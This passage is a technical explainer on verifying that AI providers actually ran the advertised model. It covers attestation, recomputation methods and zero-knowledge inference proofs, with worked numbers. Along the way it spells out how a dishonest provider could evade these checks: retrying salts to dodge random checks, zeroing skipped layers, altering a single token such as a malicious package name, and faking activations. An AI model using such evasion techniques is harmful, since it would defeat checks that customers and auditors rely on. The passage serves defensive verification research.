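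Attestation makes cheating harder even when one company owns the whole system. A provider that doesn't use it can substitute a model by changing a setting, and can later call the change a mistake. To cheat despite attestation, employees have to extract a key and build a system to forge reports. That is hard to explain as an accident, and any employee involved could disclose it. Attestation also catches honest mistakes, such as old code left in a prompt, because a provider that doesn't know about a bug has no reason to forge a report to hide it. Customers who need protection from a provider willing to forge reports need a check that doesn't rely on the provider's chips, such as recomputing some of the answers elsewhere.

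## Recomputing an inference or proving it cryptographically

Recomputing an answer is the most direct way to check it without relying on the provider's chips. The verifier needs the model's weights, the exact context and the random seed, a number that fixes every random choice the software makes. If the advertised model produced the command to install lodash, a second run should produce it again.

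Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole answer and can run it through the model in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

### Why honest runs disagree

Two runs of the same model on the same input often give different results, even without tampering, because computers round. Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

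A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines them varies with the hardware, the software and the load. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on which other customers' tokens are in the same batch.

Even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

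Software can remove most of this variation by always adding in the same order. If the verifier then uses the same hardware and software as the provider, it can demand an exact match. Matching results across different machines is harder. Verde, which has several machines repeat a computation and relies on at least one being honest, needs special software to do this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this software slows inference on a single GPU by 58–98%. Most verifiers therefore have to tolerate small differences.

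### Comparing a model's internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token, between two runs. Rounding mostly affects the small ones. In 2,000 test queries, about 91.5% of all activations at one late position had the same exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size) in both runs, compared with 99.5% of the 128 largest.

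The provider therefore records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through the 128 points these define, so the provider needs to send only its 128 coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes and a number used in the encoding takes another two, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for all the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The fingerprints for 100,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would take about 3.3 GB.

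The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. At the usual 16-bit precision, the check passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough on average. In tests on three models, the check detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss smaller deviations such as quantisation.

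A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could type a malicious install command by hand, run the genuine model over it and send the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would still match.

### Comparing the tokens themselves

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to the model's scores, called logits, and taking the highest total:

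z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed adds the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Suppose the model has just written "npm install", the temperature is 1 and each package name is a single token. The verifier computes these invented scores:

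| Candidate | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lodash | 9.0 | 0.30 | 9.30 |
| underscore | 8.2 | 1.05 | 9.25 |
| Malicious lookalike | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The difference from the verifier's choice is zero if the provider's answer contains "lodash", 0.05 if it contains "underscore", and 6.80 if it contains the lookalike. Rounding might explain the difference of 0.05, but it almost certainly can't explain 6.80.

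The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the range for hardware that runs the correct model. With 300 tokens, a service running a 4-bit version of the model scored worse than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A companion method that compares compressed activations did as well with only two tokens. But like TOPLOC, it requires the provider to send extra data and doesn't check how the tokens were chosen.

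Averaging the differences works well for finding a persistent fault but can easily miss a single changed word, such as a malicious package name. Token-DiFR also caps each difference so that rare outliers don't dominate, which would make such a change even harder to detect. A verifier looking for this kind of tampering should examine the largest individual differences. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give these more weight.

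Small changes are also harder to detect when legitimate inference runs on more than one type of hardware. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on two types of GPU, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0 using this method.

Customers of open-weight models can use Token-DiFR now. At temperature zero, sampling adds no random noise, so they don't need the host's seed. Customers of closed models can't use Token-DiFR or TOPLOC because they lack the weights, the hidden system prompt, the hidden reasoning and usually the seed.

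The provider has all of these and could use the comparison to check its own inference. Karvonen and colleagues mention an Anthropic bug that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, which sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The bug went undetected for weeks, and routine recomputation might have found it sooner. An outside auditor could run the same comparison inside a secure facility, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, if the provider allowed it.

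### How a proof can hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A provider that has published a commitment to its weights could prove to the developer that it knows weights that match the commitment and give the answer the developer received when applied to the developer's request. The developer would learn nothing else about the weights.

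Such proofs work because a random test can check a long computation with little computation of its own. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check that X times W equals Y, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and compare X(Wr) with Yr. If Y contains even one wrong entry, the two results will differ for almost every choice of r. For n-by-n matrices, the test takes about n² steps, compared with n³ for the usual way of multiplying them. Slalom, an early system that Zhou and colleagues describe, used this test to check work that a secure processor had passed to an untrusted GPU.

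In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider turns the whole computation into equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random numbers then determine which combinations of the equations it must satisfy. These numbers usually come from a hash of the commitment, so the provider can create a proof without waiting for a verifier. It can't choose the numbers, but it can try for different ones by changing the commitment slightly. Random masks keep the values the provider reveals from giving away the weights.

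Proving an inference takes a lot of computing because the provider has to process each intermediate value cryptographically. The proof's equations also use whole numbers, so most systems prove an integer copy of the model instead of the floating-point version that serves customers.

### From zkLLM to larger models

The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, after taking 986 seconds to prepare a commitment. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take more than 18 days. Separate proofs may be unnecessary, since a prover can process a finished text in one pass, but even 803 seconds is far too slow for routine use.

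*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides the proof by layer. Each layer's output commitment must equal the next layer's input commitment, so separate machines can prove the layers in parallel and an auditor can recheck any single layer. The proofs for a 12-layer model total only 83 KB.

The measured times are for very small models. At a width of 256, meaning that 256 values represent each token, the attention part of a layer took 184 seconds to prove on one processor, and the other main part took 6.3 seconds. The largest complete layer Wang measured had a width of 128 and took 94 seconds. For GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model with a width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers. An earlier system, zkGPT, had already proved a GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds, so NanoZK's main advantage is that its proofs are small and separate.

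The largest proof to date covers a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Song, the 2026 system FlashProve takes about 72 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server takes to process the same text in one pass. It still proves the computation of an integer copy of the model.

In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), integer copies of models chose the same next token as the full-precision originals at about 85% of 334,705 positions. If agreement at each position were independent, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 4% of the time. The paper reduces the proving work by committing to every layer and proving only a few. Song reports that proving five of 163 blocks for Llama 2 70B took 1,259 seconds. The paper doesn't claim that proving so few blocks authenticates a whole answer, or that its proofs hide the weights.

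Proofs that don't hide the weights would be dangerous for a closed model. *Sable* (2026), which produces proofs for open-weight models, estimates that repeated proofs of this kind would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests.

### IMMACULATE proves only a few requests

A provider has to cheat on many requests to save much money, so an auditor can deter cheating by demanding proofs for a few. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an audit.

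1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. While answering requests, it records the logits behind each choice, or a shorter list of the top candidates, and sends the customer a commitment to this record. The record takes about 1 KB per token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who is asking and demands a proof.
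4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and proves how far the recorded logits are from the exact ones.

Any lower-precision version differs a little from the full-precision model, so the auditor looks for large differences. The measure is the total variation distance between two sets of token probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For Llama 3 70B, the results were:

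| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The advertised 16-bit version | 0.017% |
| An 8-bit version | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. Across the tested models and datasets, this caught 42–99% of substituted answers but only 1.3–10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions. Guo and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate at below one in 100,000. They had to extrapolate because none of the few thousand honest answers they tested was flagged.

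A low detection rate is enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of them and the test catches 1% of the bad answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of success, and

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

requires about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. A large service handles far more requests than that every day, so it has to prove only a tiny fraction of them.

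Recording the logits caused at most a 1% drop in the number of tokens served. At 1 KB per token, the records for a billion 1,000-token answers would take up a petabyte, but the provider can delete each record after a short period if nobody asks for an audit.

The prototype ran the full-precision model inside an Intel trusted execution environment and relied on hardware attestation, not a zero-knowledge proof, to verify the result. This was 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary GPU inference. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted hardware but would require much more computation.

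The audit could expose padded reasoning, because the committed model would be unlikely to choose the extra tokens. CoIn's hash tree can't establish whether the model would have chosen them. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that the audit could expose padding, but they didn't test this. Their proof also works from the auditor's own prompt and doesn't account for a hidden system prompt.

### How FlashProve-Next works

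Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, does cover hidden prompts. It also checks the floating-point computation that produced the answer, rather than an integer copy of it. If the developer's provider used it, the failing build would go through these steps.

1. *Publishing.* The provider commits to its weights in the format it really uses, its hidden prompts, its rule for choosing tokens and the secret key that supplies the randomness. It also commits to a limit on the rounding error of each kind of operation. All this goes into one public value, called model_id, along with a one-time proof that the weights are properly encoded.
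2. *Serving.* The developer's request includes a nonce. The model runs as usual while extra software records the numbers that go into and come out of each major operation.
3. *Committing.* After the answer is complete, the provider puts the record into a Merkle tree and fixes its root.
4. *Selecting.* A hash of the root, the request and the answer determines which pieces of the computation and which tokens the proof will check.
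5. *Proving.* For each selected piece, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the recorded input into the recorded output, within the rounding limit. For each selected token, it proves that the committed rule and key could have produced that choice.
6. *Verifying.* Anyone with model_id, the request, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary computer.

Each check starts from the recorded input of one piece, so rounding errors don't accumulate over the whole model. The error limits still have to suit the hardware. In early tests, a default setting in PyTorch, the software that ran the model, caused many unaltered operations to exceed the limits, in one case by a factor of 39. After Song changed the settings, five models on a newer GPU passed about 3.8 million checks without a false rejection. The stricter arithmetic reduced throughput by 1.2–2.7%.

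The proof would fail if the provider ran a system prompt other than the committed one, so the provider would have to publish a new model_id whenever it changed the prompt. The proof also covers the hidden reasoning and the reasoning-effort setting. If a router replaced lodash in the command, the developer's copy of the answer would no longer match the proof.

### How many random checks are enough

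If half of the computation is bad, one random check misses the bad half with probability 0.5, and k random checks all miss it with probability 0.5^k. Ten checks would all miss it about one time in 1,000.

Ten would be far too few, because the provider can retry. Changing a random salt in the commitment changes the hash, which selects different pieces. A dishonest provider could keep doing this until the checks fell only on good ones. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40, about one in a trillion:

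2^64 × 0.5^k ≤ 2^−40

This gives k = 104. Song reserves half of the permitted failure chance for other parts of the proof, which raises k to 105.

The proof needs 105 checks in each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation for generated tokens, and the choice of each token. If the first two pools were combined, a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt would account for only about 5% of the computation, so a cheaper model could write the whole answer and stay far below the 50% threshold.

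A stricter threshold requires more checks:

| Bad share that the proof must detect | Checks per pool | Total checks | Proving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times as much |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times as much |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times as much |

The developer or an auditor can also supply the random numbers after the provider has committed to its record, so the provider can't search for a favourable selection in advance. In this mode, Song allows for fewer attempts and accepts a failure chance of about one in a million, which requires 51 checks per pool, or 153 in total.

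### What the default threshold still permits

Under the default guarantee, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response, or skip just under half of the computation in each pool, and still satisfy the condition that the proof establishes.

Song writes that the proof would still accept such a response. That seems too pessimistic, because a proof fails whenever a check falls on a bad piece. How often the provider can retry is what matters in practice. The table assumes that all the computation is honest and only the tokens have been changed.

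| Tokens replaced | Chance that 105 checks all miss | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2 × 10^−31 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 30% | 5 × 10^−17 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10% | 0.0016% | About 64,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 81% | 1 or 2 |

Replacing 49% of the tokens would take far more than the 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) attempts that Song allows for. Replacing 30% would stay within that limit, and a computer can easily make 64,000 attempts. If the auditor supplies the random numbers and the provider gets only one try, a response with 10% of its tokens replaced would pass the 51 token checks about 0.5% of the time.

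The last row covers the malicious package name, which may be a single token. A provider that changed it would probably pass at the first attempt. Song deliberately excludes such small changes because a provider that has already done the full computation saves nothing by making them. That reasoning applies to a provider trying to cut costs, but not to one trying to sabotage a customer.

Cheating to save money usually affects much more than half of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting another small model made 82% of the computation incorrect, weighted by cost, and using 4-bit or simulated 8-bit weights made 68% incorrect.

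Song also found a way around the first version of these checks. A provider could skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs. Zero multiplied by any weights is zero, so almost every check would pass. This saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as bad. Song now counts a piece of the computation as bad if any of the nearby pieces it depends on is bad, which raised the share counted as bad to 99%.

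### Proving times

The table gives the total time for each proof, including preparation. The first version ran on a consumer GPU and the others on a larger professional one, so the improvement doesn't come from the software alone.

| Model | Checks | Time to prove | Time to verify | What the proof covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 65 minutes | 12.0 s | A full response with hidden reasoning |
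| Qwen3-0.6B, later version | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 10.8 s | A full response without hidden reasoning |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 4.6 minutes | 7.2 s | A full response, with too few checks for security |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not comparable | 1.5 s | 0.02 s | Some matrix multiplications, with their weights revealed |

The result for the 30-billion-parameter model leaves out most of the problem because it doesn't connect the multiplications to the answer the customer received. The 4-billion-parameter test checked only two tokens, so a response with half its tokens replaced would pass that check a quarter of the time.

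The largest model with a full set of checks therefore has 0.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of Llama 3 70B. Even at that size, the later version needed 100 GiB of memory and took about 103 times as long to prove an answer as to generate it. Proving one response in 100 would roughly double the provider's computation. Song leaves full proofs for closed models with at least 30 billion parameters to future work.

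Recording during normal use reduced the number of tokens served by 53–85% in the first version. The later version reduced it by only 1.2–13.1% on Qwen3-4B, with the largest losses on long prompts.

A proof that takes nine and a half minutes can reveal a problem only after the developer's agent has run a command, so a quick signature from the provider remains the better defence against a router.

### What the proof leaves out

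The proof doesn't cover text that other models write, including reasoning summaries. A provider could therefore prove that the main model reasoned properly and then show the developer a misleading summary. To close this gap, the provider would have to commit to the summarising model under its own model_id and prove the summary separately. The same applies to safety filters and to models that shorten long conversations.

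Other exclusions come from the design of the checks:

- The model may decide by itself to reason less, as long as the committed prompt and settings are in use.
- A tool can return false information. The proof only shows that the model received it.
- In long conversations, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the result. With perfect knowledge of which to ignore, it could skip up to 55% of the computation at 32,000 tokens, or 37% with an extra measurement that Song now uses by default.
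- A provider could erase most of the model's internal record of the prompt at one layer and keep the later layers consistent. Song estimates that this could remove 92% of the prompt's computation in an 80-layer model while only about 4% counted as bad. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers.

The first version also rejects requests that set the temperature, and it doesn't cover log-probabilities. Like an attested hash, model_id can't show that a closed model was ever as good as its advertised name suggests.

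### Proofs or trust in a chip maker

Attested hardware reduces a busy provider's output only slightly, while FlashProve-Next multiplies the computing for each proved response by about 100. Attested hardware is therefore the only realistic way at present to check every response of a large model.

With hardware attestation, a provider could extract a chip's attestation key and forge reports. FlashProve-Next has no equivalent key. Its security argument assumes that the provider already knows every secret in the system, so stealing those secrets would expose private data but wouldn't help anyone forge a proof.

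Users still have to trust the mathematics and the software. Song has computer-checked proofs of much of the security argument, including the number of checks needed. These proofs don't yet connect the program that builds the equations to the theorems about those equations, so a programming error could still let a false proof through. Few people can inspect a chip, but independent experts could look for such errors in the published code.

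A provider could combine the two methods, using attested hardware for every response and proofs for an occasional one. At the overhead Song measured on the smallest model, proving one response in 10,000 would add about 1% to the computation. If 10% of responses came from a substitute model and a proof always exposed the substitution, checking 29 randomly chosen responses would give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The customer or auditor would have to choose the responses after the provider had committed to its records. Otherwise, the provider could use the right model only for responses it knew would be checked.

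Neither method helps customers whose provider refuses to take part. As of December 2026, no major provider appears to offer such proofs to its API customers.
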